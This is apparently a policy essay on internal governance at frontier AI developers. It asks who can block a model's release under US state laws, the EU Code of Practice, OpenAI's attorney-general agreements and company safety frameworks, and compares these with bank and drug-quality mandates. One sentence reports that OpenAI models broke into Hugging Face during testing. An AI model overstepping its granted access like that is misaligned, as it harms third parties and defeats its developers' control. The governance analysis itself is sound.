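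The act never requires a company to designate or empower anyone, though. An auditor who finds that the person responsible for safety is junior, or senior but powerless, has found a weakness but not necessarily a violation. It is also unclear what standard the auditor should apply. It would be useful to ask for every occasion on which the head of safety objected to a release, and what happened next. An auditor with a right to all reasonably necessary materials could find this out. An auditor could also check only the head of safety's rank on the organisation chart, which would not show whether those objections had any effect.

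The act doesn't specify who inside the company receives the auditor's report. The report goes to "the large frontier developer", which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. No board committee or officer has a right to see it first. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, anonymous staff complaints must reach the directors every quarter, so it's odd that the auditor's findings don't have to.

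The Sarbanes-Oxley Act took the choice of auditor away from management. The Illinois act forbids the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result, but it lets management choose the auditor, negotiate the fee and decide whether to hire the firm again. An auditor who finds that the chief executive has left the head of safety without any power may therefore be reporting that finding to the chief executive.

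Publication partly makes up for this, because directors, employees and journalists can read the summary. But the company may redact the report to protect trade secrets or security, among other things, and the state gets only the redacted version even if it requests the report. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full text.

### The OpenAI agreements

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a company that the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, and both asked for concessions in return. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign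 that tracks the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in the two resulting documents.

The main provision for internal disputes concerns OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board. The committee can oversee and review the development of OpenAI's technology and stop the release of a new product, according to a statement by the Delaware attorney general reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). No other American rule or agreement described above gives anyone inside an AI company the power to refuse a launch.

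The California Attorney General (2025) also required a provision in the company's charter under which its board must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when it deals with safety and security issues. The rule extends to decisions connected with the committee's work. Not For Private Gain calls this the most important concession. The provision addresses almost exactly the defect that Wishnick found in bank risk committees, whose members have the authority to object but share the shareholders' appetite for risk.

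However, the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director who wants to launch a model can sincerely argue that people benefit from having it sooner. The provision rules out the need for revenue as a reason to launch, but a director can still argue that the tests are uninformative and the model will help doctors. Directors also have to recognise a question as one of safety before the rule applies, and a launch date can look like an ordinary commercial matter.

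The committee is only partly independent of the company. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that, within a year of the restructuring, the nonprofit's board must have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board, including the committee's chair. The other committee members may sit on both boards, so they could review a launch they had already supported as company directors. According to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, only the nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, which gives it considerable formal power over the company.

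Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. In November 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that he attends the company's board meetings and receives all the safety and security information that its directors receive. This stops the company from briefing its board while leaving the committee out, but it helps less if management tells neither. The reported terms give OpenAI's head of safety no right to bring an objection to Kolter, so an overruled safety team might still have to find an informal way to reach the one body that could help.

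It is hard to tell whether the committee has used its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask the company to delay a release until certain safeguards were in place. He would not say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an advocacy group, thinks the nonprofit's control is illusory. He told the Inquirer there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". The nonprofit's board did dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave, so the episode arguably supports Weissman. The new agreements strengthen the committee's formal authority, but they can't do much about a threat of mass resignation.

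A power to stop releases also cannot prevent harm that happens before release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, when only the committee's vaguer power to oversee and review development could have applied.

### Proposals and powers in Washington

Federal policy could undo much of what the states have done. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in a later framework the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI development. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the New York and California acts as prime targets. If Congress overrode them without replacing them with something similar, a company's published promises about who approves a release would lose most of their legal force. The OpenAI agreements would probably survive because they are based on charity and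 company law.

Anthropic has circulated its own federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, and Anthropic has promised to make that wording more precise. These provisions concern what outsiders may do to a company. A judge would consider how dangerous the model is, and the head of safety's approval would make little difference. Her objection might still matter, since a memo recording it would be among the best evidence the government could find.

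The existing federal check applies before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before launch. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework has become a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Companies have good reason not to treat it as fully optional. In the same month as the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

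The timing may be the most useful part for a safety team, because if the company hands over its model 30 days before launch, product staff can't easily complain that three more weeks of testing will delay them. The head of safety can also warn that government testers may find whatever her own team missed, which a chief executive will understand. But the government can test the model without learning that anyone inside the company objected. It can also overrule the whole company, including safety staff who thought the model was ready. Outsiders can't easily judge how often it does so, or on what grounds, because by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

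## How AI developers have filled the required roles

The Code of Practice and the state laws mostly let each developer decide who answers for safety, so the assignments are in documents that the developers write. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a frontier safety policy, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a new or revised framework since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so their frameworks show how developers describe these roles now that a law requires some description.

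The table below includes two bodies that each exist at only one company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a committee of senior staff that reviews whether a model's safeguards are good enough. "Not stated" means the document at the head of the column names no person or body for the role, although the company may well have one.

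| Role | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns severe risk | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Monitors it | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group | Not stated |
| Decides on release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated; company leadership, under a 2025 policy | Not stated |
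| Can also stop a release | Board and Trust, in one situation | Not stated; Safety and Security Committee, under the 2025 state agreements | Not stated |
| Receives the monitor's view | Board and Trust, after the decision | Not stated; company leadership, under the 2025 policy | Not stated |
| Oversees | Board and Trust | Board of OpenAI Ireland, for EU purposes | Unnamed "governance bodies" |
| Provides assurance | Outside reviewers, in some cases | Outside auditors, for information security | Not stated |

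None of the three documents names an owner of the risk. Under the Code's presumption, the owners would be people like the heads of research and product, and the companies may think this too obvious to write down. The regulator, the AI Office, may also know more than the public does. It receives the full text of OpenAI's framework under the Code, and OpenAI describes its own document as the public summary.

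### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives its monitor more authority than the Code asks for. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and release decisions based on the company's risk assessments, checks that safety work has enough resources, and interprets the policy where it calls for judgment. The officer and the chief executive also approve the Risk Report, a public assessment of the dangers of the company's models published every three to six months. They make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any development or release plans that depend on it.

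Read literally, the policy requires two signatures for a release, so the officer could block it by refusing to sign. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two signatories. It also doesn't specify who appoints or dismisses the officer, so a chief executive who disliked the officer's decision could perhaps replace them.

Anthropic's board and the Trust normally hear about a Risk Report after its approval. The chief executive and the officer must promptly send them the decision, the report and staff feedback on it. A written objection from the safety staff would therefore reach the directors even if the chief executive rejected it. But Anthropic does not issue a Risk Report with each release, so the directors could receive the objection weeks after the launch.

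The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves, as well as the chief executive and the officer, when what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. For example, the product staff in the release dispute might argue that a competitor already sells a model that is just as good at hacking, so one more will make little difference. Requiring the extra approval is sensible because every developer can make the same argument about the others, and all of them can then release models that none would have released alone.

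Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is less strict about the same argument. It lists the abilities and safeguards of other companies' public models among the factors in deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and requires no extra approval for decisions that rely on them.

It is doubtful whether Anthropic's officer meets the Code's test of independence, which excludes anyone responsible for research or product development. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the post in 2024, according to AI Productivity. His predecessor, Sam McCandlish, was the chief technology officer. The 2026 policy doesn't name the current holder or bar executives who run research from the post. If such an executive held it, Anthropic would need either another executive as its monitor to benefit from the Code's presumption, or to explain to the AI Office why its arrangement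 was suitable anyway.

There may be a reasonable explanation for giving these roles to co-founders and scientists. A co-founder can probably refuse a chief executive more safely than a risk manager hired last year can, and a scientist is harder to mislead about what a test result means. The drawback is that the officer may have spent a year building the model they must now decide whether to approve for release.

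Anthropic has gone further on assurance. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). This resembles an audit committee's power over the accounting firm. Unless the Trust requests one, an outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that matters to the assessment.

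Anthropic also hires a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures. Anthropic says this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the officer approved a release without assessing whether the approval was justified.

### What investors would be buying

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which opened its governance to scrutiny by investors. The Trust will elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders will control 50.1 percent of the general vote, including the vote on the remaining directors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a director, and the president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board.

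In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) accepts that the Trust has substantial power and that the release process contains real safeguards, including a board committee on safety and risk. He asks how the company would resolve a disagreement among management, the board and the Trust, and whether the arrangements would survive a missed revenue target. His most practical suggestion is that, before the board approves a launch, a company's finance chief should model a 90-day delay. If that delay would cause a financial crisis, the right to pause is much weaker than it appears, whoever holds it.

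Outside shareholders will find it hard to hold the company to the Trust's terms. To sue over the trust agreement, an investor or group must have held at least 10 percent of a defined block of votes for a year and must keep them until the case ends. Other investors must rely on the trustees, the company or the founders to enforce the agreement.

Once Anthropic's shares are listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley rules will also apply to it, giving its audit committee legal authority over the accounting firm. The Trust's say over the people who check Anthropic's Risk Reports will still depend on a policy that the board can amend.

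### OpenAI's advisory group and its Irish board

OpenAI's arrangement is closer to the three lines model. According to OpenAI's April 2025 announcement of its updated Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving a release, further testing or stronger safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. In the release dispute, the group could recommend finishing the tests and the leadership could launch anyway. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could then stop the launch, if it knew about the recommendation.

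OpenAI's newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, adds little about people. Its section on responsibility for managing risk names two legal entities and one board. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland for complying with the Code. The directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". The framework states that a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved" for release, but does not name an approver.

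A subsidiary's board is an odd choice to oversee a risk that arises mostly at the parent company. The Irish directors have some leverage because their company is the legal provider of the models in the EU and could presumably decline to offer one there. They would have much less influence over a launch in the United States, or over how researchers in San Francisco use a model before launch.

The Code's independence test is also hard to apply to the advisory group. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes it as a cross-functional group of company leaders, which could easily include people from research or product. That would be fine for an advisory committee, but it leaves unclear whether any member would pass the test.

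OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If OpenAI did this consistently, it would help a safety team whose tests are unfinished, because product staff could not argue that a model is safe just because it has not yet failed.

The two companies also differ in how easily an executive could change the rules before a launch. OpenAI allows itself 30 days to publish a material update, the longest delay that California permits. It presents these updates to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", which is weaker than seeking their approval. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. A chief executive who wanted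 to drop the requirement for the officer's approval before a launch would therefore have to persuade the directors first.

### Google DeepMind's unnamed reviewers

Google DeepMind added a three-sentence section on governance to its framework in April 2026. The section describes the governance structure as "well-established", states that responsibilities for assessing and mitigating risk are clear at all levels of the organisation, and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalating problems.

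The governance section of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes close to repeating the Code's requirement instead of explaining how the company meets it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research organisation GovAI, praises the new version for catching some risks earlier but finds the governance section thin. The section does not identify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. An outsider can't apply the Code's independence test to Google DeepMind because the company has not named a monitor.

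The framework also allows an "appropriate governance function" to approve a small release, such as one to a few trusted testers, without the usual assessment of dangerous capabilities. The function must first find the remaining risk acceptable. The exception is reasonable because developers need outside testers to find problems, but it would be useful to know whether the people who apply it work for the head of product.

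A company as large as Google very probably answers these questions in internal charters, but California's penalties give it a reason to leave the answers out of its framework.

### Promises in one document, legal duties in another

California's SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own frontier AI framework, so it matters which document is the framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it said SB 53 requires, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says it reflects what the company believes best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

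The officer's power to approve releases is in the voluntary document. California's attorney general could presumably enforce it as part of the compliance framework only to the extent that the framework repeats it. OpenAI has made a similar division. Its Frontier Governance Framework is the legal document, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs releases. A court might have to decide whether that reference makes the appendix enforceable.

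The GovAI reviewer considers this separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google DeepMind's decision to keep a single document. I think the content of the binding document matters more than the number of documents. Google DeepMind's governance section is general enough that almost any decision process would satisfy it. Separate documents may make companies more willing to promise more than the law requires.

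### What changed after the laws took effect

Most of the roles existed before the laws did. Anthropic has committed to having a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version of its policy in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and OpenAI's advisory group was already making recommendations in April 2025. GovAI also says that company frameworks like these served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. When legislators borrow from existing practice, the leading companies will already comply, much as most large banks already had a risk committee when Congress required one.

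The biggest change at Anthropic was to the rules that the officer applies. The May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* linked capability levels to required safeguards, and the company had originally promised to pause development if it could not implement them in time. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model.

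The new policy makes the officer's judgment more important and possibly harder to defend. Under the old one, an officer who opposed a release could point to a missing safeguard that the company had promised. Now the officer has to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits, and a chief executive can sincerely disagree.

Anthropic does not credit the law for any of this. Anthropic (2026) attributed the changes in version 3.0 to more than two years' experience with the policy. In its later changelog, the company does not attribute the Trust's new powers, or any other governance change, to a statute. One of those changes, in July 2026, slightly reduced internal scrutiny. The company had promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who hold ordinary clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, saying that some material is too sensitive for a growing workforce.

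OpenAI (2026) presented the Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices align with California's SB 53 and the EU Code. The Irish board's oversight is the only role in the three documents that regulation clearly shaped. Google DeepMind's new governance section appeared in the first version published after SB 53 took effect, but it calls the structure "well-established", which suggests that the law led the company to describe its existing structure without changing it.

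### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), the dispute was over whether the model could work by itself over long periods. OpenAI said its framework required certain safeguards only for models with that ability, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. A spokesperson said that the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process, that proxy tests had shown no long-range autonomy, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

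OpenAI has also acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it uses proxies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode rejected the company's reading and accused it of refusing to admit that it had not followed its plan.

The disagreement resembles the research staff's complaint in the release dispute, except that here the doubtful tests favoured a launch. OpenAI may still have been right, since even a rough test can be enough when a model falls far short. But the company wrote the condition, chose the proxies and relied on its own advisory group to confirm the result. The group's agreement shows that OpenAI consulted its monitor, but not whether anyone in the group argued for the safeguards.

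When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy, and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. A safety team would probably welcome the extra time, but the company alone decided that the lapses posed little risk and that the rule should change.

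### Grading the documents

Outside assessors mostly have to work from the same published texts. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code's measures on release decisions, responsibilities and resources. The Meta and xAI documents dated from July and August 2025. Within eight months of the comparison, Anthropic rewrote its framework, Google DeepMind revised its own and OpenAI added a second one, so grades based on the 2025 texts are a poor guide to the current ones.

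The main limitation, which newer texts would not remove, is that published frameworks show who has formal authority but seldom whose view prevailed. An assessor can give Anthropic credit for an officer who must approve releases, but cannot learn from the policy whether the officer has ever refused one. Google DeepMind could have a safety council that blocks launches every month and get no credit for it, because the assessor sees only the published framework.

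Anthropic's Risk Reports could eventually provide better evidence. If the company starts using a powerful model internally between two reports, the later report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable given what the company has since learned. A candid account would mention who objected, but the policy does not require that detail. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the text, so they would be approving an assessment of their own decisions.

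## Whether a mandated safety function would settle disputes inside an AI developer

Anthropic's board can amend the policy that gives its Responsible Scaling Officer a say over releases, and Google DeepMind does not publish who decides on its releases. A legislature could limit that discretion by requiring every frontier AI developer to have a safety function with fixed powers. The older mandates in finance and pharmaceuticals offer several models, which differ most in what they allow the required function to stop.

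| Law | Holder | Decision right | Independence | Reporting line | Resources | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 301 | Audit committee | Hires, pays and dismisses the auditor | All members independent | Auditor reports to the committee | Own advisers, at the company's expense | Delisting |
| Federal Reserve, Regulation YY | Risk committee and chief risk officer (CRO) | Committee approves policies; CRO can't stop a trade | Independent chair; processes to keep risk staff independent | CRO to committee and chief executive | No set amount | Supervisory action, mostly against the bank |
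| US drug rules, section 211.22 | Quality unit | Approves or rejects batches, procedures and specifications | Not specified | Not specified | Access to laboratories | Unapproved product is illegal to sell |
| EU medicines directive | Qualified Person | Certifies each batch | No protection from dismissal | Register open to inspectors | Necessary facilities | Suspension of the individual |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Named senior managers | None added | Risk committee chair answers for the CRO's | Shown on the bank's own map | Left to other rules | Personal penalty |
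| EU data protection law | Data protection officer | None | No instructions; no dismissal for doing the job | Highest level of management | Necessary resources and access to data | Fine on the organisation |
| EU Code of Practice, if a company follows the presumption | Board committee, risk owners, monitor and auditor | None for the monitor | Monitor may not run research or product development | Only assurance goes to the board | "Appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power | Fine on the company under the AI Act |
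| California and New York AI laws | Whoever the company names | Whatever the company promises | Whatever the company promises | In California, staff reports reach directors quarterly | None guaranteed | Fine on the company |

A law could give a safety officer both the quality unit's veto and a data protection officer's protection from dismissal. But that would give a lot of power to someone who may be wrong, because the chief executive could neither overrule nor easily remove them.

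### The release dispute under four rules

The assumption here is that the chief executive in the release dispute wants to launch, even though the hacking tests are unfinished and the research staff think the tests measure the wrong thing, because a head of safety doesn't need a law if the chief executive already agrees with her.

Under a copy of the drug rule, the head of safety wins the dispute, because the launch needs her approval. Any change to the tests needs it too, since the rule in the eCFR covers procedures and specifications as well as products. But if the specification calls for ten tests and her team has finished six, she can't waive the other four, even if the research staff have persuaded her that they are useless. She has to approve a new specification first, which at least makes her write down why the tests changed. The research staff can draft that specification and argue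 for it. Product staff can put some of the new model's abilities into an update of the old one, which might not be treated as a new product, and the chief executive can look for someone to replace her.

Under a copy of the bank rule, product staff would win a dispute with the safety function unless the directors intervened. The head of safety could take her objection directly to the board's risk committee, which could adopt a policy against launching before testing ends. But the Federal Reserve requires the committee to meet only once a quarter, and a launch may be days away. Even if the directors do nothing, the committee must document its proceedings, including its risk-management decisions. A bank examiner could later read that the directors heard the objection and did not act, which gives her useful leverage over directors who expect the minutes to be read.

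The EU Code also leaves the launch decision to the chief executive, provided that the company has found the risk acceptable. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to update its report on a model if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because of a development that undermines the external validity of the tests. So if the company cleared its previous model with the same tests, a convincing memo in which the research staff argue that those tests don't predict real hacking would arguably require it to revisit its case for that model too. This gives the head of research a reason to help fix the tests. If the head of safety still loses the dispute, she can go to the AI Office, which can fine the company but probably won't act before the launch.

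Under California's or New York's law, the result depends on wording that the company chose. The framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, shows how hard that result can be to predict. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), G42's governance board consists of the two executives in charge of responsible AI, the executive who handles technology risk and the company's top lawyer. Judging by their titles, none of them runs research or product development. The board reviews safety protocols, risk assessments and escalation decisions, but it is unclear whether it can refuse a launch. The assessment gave G42 90 percent for having such a committee and zero for naming risk owners.

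If a framework like G42's were binding, the head of safety would have a stronger case by citing another commitment in it, under which the company must run in-depth evaluations whenever preliminary ones can't rule out a hazardous ability. Launching a model halfway through those evaluations would appear to breach that commitment. Product staff could reply that the preliminary results had ruled the ability out, or they could persuade the company to amend the framework.

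### Batches and models

Only the drug rule lets the head of safety decide, so it matters whether a rule written for medicines would work for an AI model. The quality unit's veto depends on several conditions in drug manufacturing. The unit rejects a discrete batch, using a specification that everyone knows before the results arrive. Inspectors return to the plant, and a drug that leaves it without approval is illegal to sell.

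A drug company either releases a batch of thirty thousand bottles of eye drops or holds it back, and doesn't improve the bottles afterwards, whereas an AI developer can keep changing a model after release. The Code allows for one model existing in many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, and its rule for changes is fairly sensible. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its case for accepting the risk, it must complete a new full assessment before it ships the change. Extra training, new tools and more computing power for each answer can all undermine that case.

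But somebody has to decide that a change is material, and small changes add up. A model that gets 3 percent better at hacking every two weeks is 47 percent better after six months, though no single update seems worth disputing. The Code generally requires a new report on a company's most capable models every six months, and its safety margin is supposed to allow for later improvements. A head of safety with a veto would also need the right to measure each update against the last version she approved, rather than the version just before it.

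Unlike a drug batch in quarantine, an AI model can do harm while the company is testing it or using it for its own work, so a veto at launch comes too late to prevent that harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal use than on public release, and cites researchers who suspect that internal governance of these decisions may be largely absent. Signatories of the Code do promise to run lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, and to proceed with use as well as sale only if risks are acceptable. The closest parallel in a drug factory is the quality unit's approval of procedures before production begins. At an AI developer, the head of safety would approve the conditions under which staff may first run a new model with access to real systems.

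The disputed tests are the hardest problem. Everyone at the eye drop plant accepts that the laboratory is measuring the active ingredient, so a properly run test that finds 84 percent of the labelled amount ends the argument. At the AI developer, the research staff doubt that the hacking tests measure hacking, and a veto would decide whose view prevails without establishing whether the tests are valid.

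Drug makers have a similar problem with sterility, so they rely on evidence about the manufacturing process. A developer could likewise specify in advance how much time and computing power its evaluators will have, and require them to test a version of the model without safeguards. Safety and research staff could agree to these terms even if they still disagree about what a particular score means.

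A legislature could supply the other two features of the drug factory. The first is inspection by a regulator. The FDA has thousands of sites to inspect, whereas the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In 2025 they asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, which would be more than six per company even if there were 15. A unit that size could visit every developer often, if it could hire people able to judge what they saw. The second feature would be a rule making it unlawful to release a model without the named officer's approval, regardless of how the model later behaved. The California and New York laws and the Code contain no such rule.

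The case for a mandated safety function is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A company can recall eye drops, but not weights that other people have already copied. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that after the weights have been copied, there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

### Offices without power

Optimists expect mandates to end disputes by making them pointless. A production manager who knows that the release decision legally belongs to someone else has little reason to keep fighting for it, and the person who refuses a release can point to the law instead of arguing with a colleague. A legal mandate is also harder to withdraw than a veto that a chief executive voluntarily gives the head of safety, which can be revoked when a competitor launches a product. Evidence on audit committees gives this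 view some support, since they became much more active after 2002, although finance chiefs kept considerable influence over audit fees.

Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and organisations, gave the best-known reasons for doubt. *Organizations and Law* (2024), an episode of the academic podcast Talking About Organizations, summarises two of her articles. The first, from 1992, examines how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. Many created new offices and positions to deal with the law.

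Edelman argued that firms are likely to do this when a law is ambiguous, regulates their procedures and has weak enforcement. If an office survives a legal challenge, or never faces one, other firms copy it. Such offices can spread this way whether or not they reduce discrimination.

Edelman's second article, written with two colleagues in 1999, is about internal grievance procedures. Employers came to believe that these procedures would shield them from liability. Some courts then accepted them as evidence of a reasonable effort to comply, which made the belief partly true. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, call this process legal endogeneity, meaning that common arrangements among employers influence what judges count as compliance. Edelman (2016) developed the theory into a book, *Working Law*.

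The AI rules fit her description fairly well. The Code requires "appropriate" resources, the state laws require a description of governance practices, and enforcement has barely begun. Companies have also influenced the law as she described, since legislators drew on developers' own safety frameworks. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics staff in industry, concludes that AI policy is subject to legal endogeneity.

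METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, drawn mainly from the Code, with a section on responsibility for risk. It should help a company that has never written a framework. But a company could also easily copy from it to produce a respectable section on responsibility without changing who makes any decisions.

There is only a little evidence that safety functions inside AI developers are becoming symbolic. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews five years of research and reports that many organisations are formalising roles, committees and internal reviews. It warns that these can become symbolic if they don't shape product decisions, and suggests that this may already be starting. However, the review covers responsible AI work in general, so it doesn't establish that this is happening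 at frontier developers.

Not every new office is a sham. Some courts rejected employers' view of grievance procedures and held the employers liable anyway. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a response to Edelman's book, argues that managers' reworking of discrimination law often harms equality at work, but not always. The drug rule leaves less room for a sham office because it specifies who approves a batch and makes unapproved batches illegal, although the FDA still finds many weak quality units.

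### How vague law strengthened some privacy officers

*Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) compared leading companies in the United States, Germany, France and Spain. American and German privacy officers had high rank, and their companies put specialists into business units to raise concerns while products were still being designed. Spanish companies mostly left privacy to central legal staff, and French companies varied a lot. Bamberger and Mulligan's later book, *Privacy on the Ground*, reports the same split between countries with ambiguous rules and more rule-bound ones. The American result is nearly the opposite of what Edelman's account predicts, since the country's vague and patchy privacy law should have produced weak privacy officers.

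Their explanation is that French and Spanish regulators set detailed requirements, so a company needed somebody to follow instructions. American managers couldn't predict what the law or their customers would expect next, so they deferred to an expert who could. One American officer's bosses had asked for "a wonderful privacy program and you tell us what that means".

Bamberger and Mulligan's research involved more than sixty interviews in North America and Europe between 2008 and 2012, with initial interviews lasting 90 to 135 minutes. They asked academics, lawyers, regulators, journalists and others to identify the leading privacy officers, then interviewed those officers along with regulators and outside lawyers. They also examined organisation charts and internal documents, and talked to engineers and managers who carried out the policies. They state that the answers do not generalise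 to companies at large, so the method is good for learning how admired officers work but poor for learning about most others. The research also relies heavily on privacy officers' own accounts of their influence, and it provides better evidence of their rank and resources than of whether customers suffered fewer breaches of privacy.

Ambiguity probably did not produce these results by itself. In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, the earlier American part of the project, Bamberger and Mulligan also point to the Federal Trade Commission's emergence as a privacy regulator, and to pressure from campaigners, markets and the media. German law gave privacy officers firmer support by requiring companies above a certain size to appoint one and by protecting the officer's job, independence and access to the board. Germany is therefore evidence for a mandate as well as for open-ended rules.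 In France, many companies had begun to designate privacy officers, but designation alone had not made them influential experts.

Spain's experience suggests that strict enforcement is not always enough. Its regulator imposed highly public sanctions but used them to emphasise formal requirements, and companies concentrated on those. Edelman's work and the privacy research agree more than they first seem to, since both suggest that an office stays weak when a company can satisfy the law with a procedure. Ambiguity in the law seems to help the officer when outsiders can penalise the company for a bad result.

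A broad duty to keep risks acceptable could help a head of safety, because the chief executive would need someone to explain what the duty means. The chief executive would also have good reason to listen if a wrong answer could cost the company 3 percent of worldwide turnover. But he might ask the general counsel instead, as Spanish companies in effect did with privacy. Requiring a safety function would at least make it harder to leave out the people who understand the tests.

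### Where the dispute moves next

People who lose under a new rule will look for a decision that it leaves open. The obvious one is the choice of officer, as powerful chief executives' influence over audit committees suggests. AI developers have a particular difficulty because many of the people who understand frontier models have spent their careers in research, and a strict independence rule could exclude most of them. A chief executive could then comply by hiring an experienced risk manager from a bank, who would be independent but might not know enough about the models to object.

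The question of which risks are covered attracts less attention. Under the Code, every signatory must assess a short list of specified risks and then identify any others by a set process. It must define measurable tiers of danger for the specified risks, but may use different criteria for the others if tiers are unsuitable. Testers might find, for example, that the new model is unusually good at making lonely users dependent on it. How the company classifies this finding may matter more than anything the head of safety later says about the evidence. The company has to find the risk acceptable before launch if it classifies it as systemic, whereas the head of product can deal with the finding alone if it is classified as a product quality issue.

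A research team that picks the benchmarks for a danger threshold could also keep a model away from the safety team without overruling anybody. G42's framework, for example, presumes that a model is below a danger threshold if it scores lower on relevant open-source benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have found to be definitively below that threshold. This is a reasonable way to avoid wasting effort on weak models, but whoever picks the benchmarks helps to determine which models get a full evaluation.

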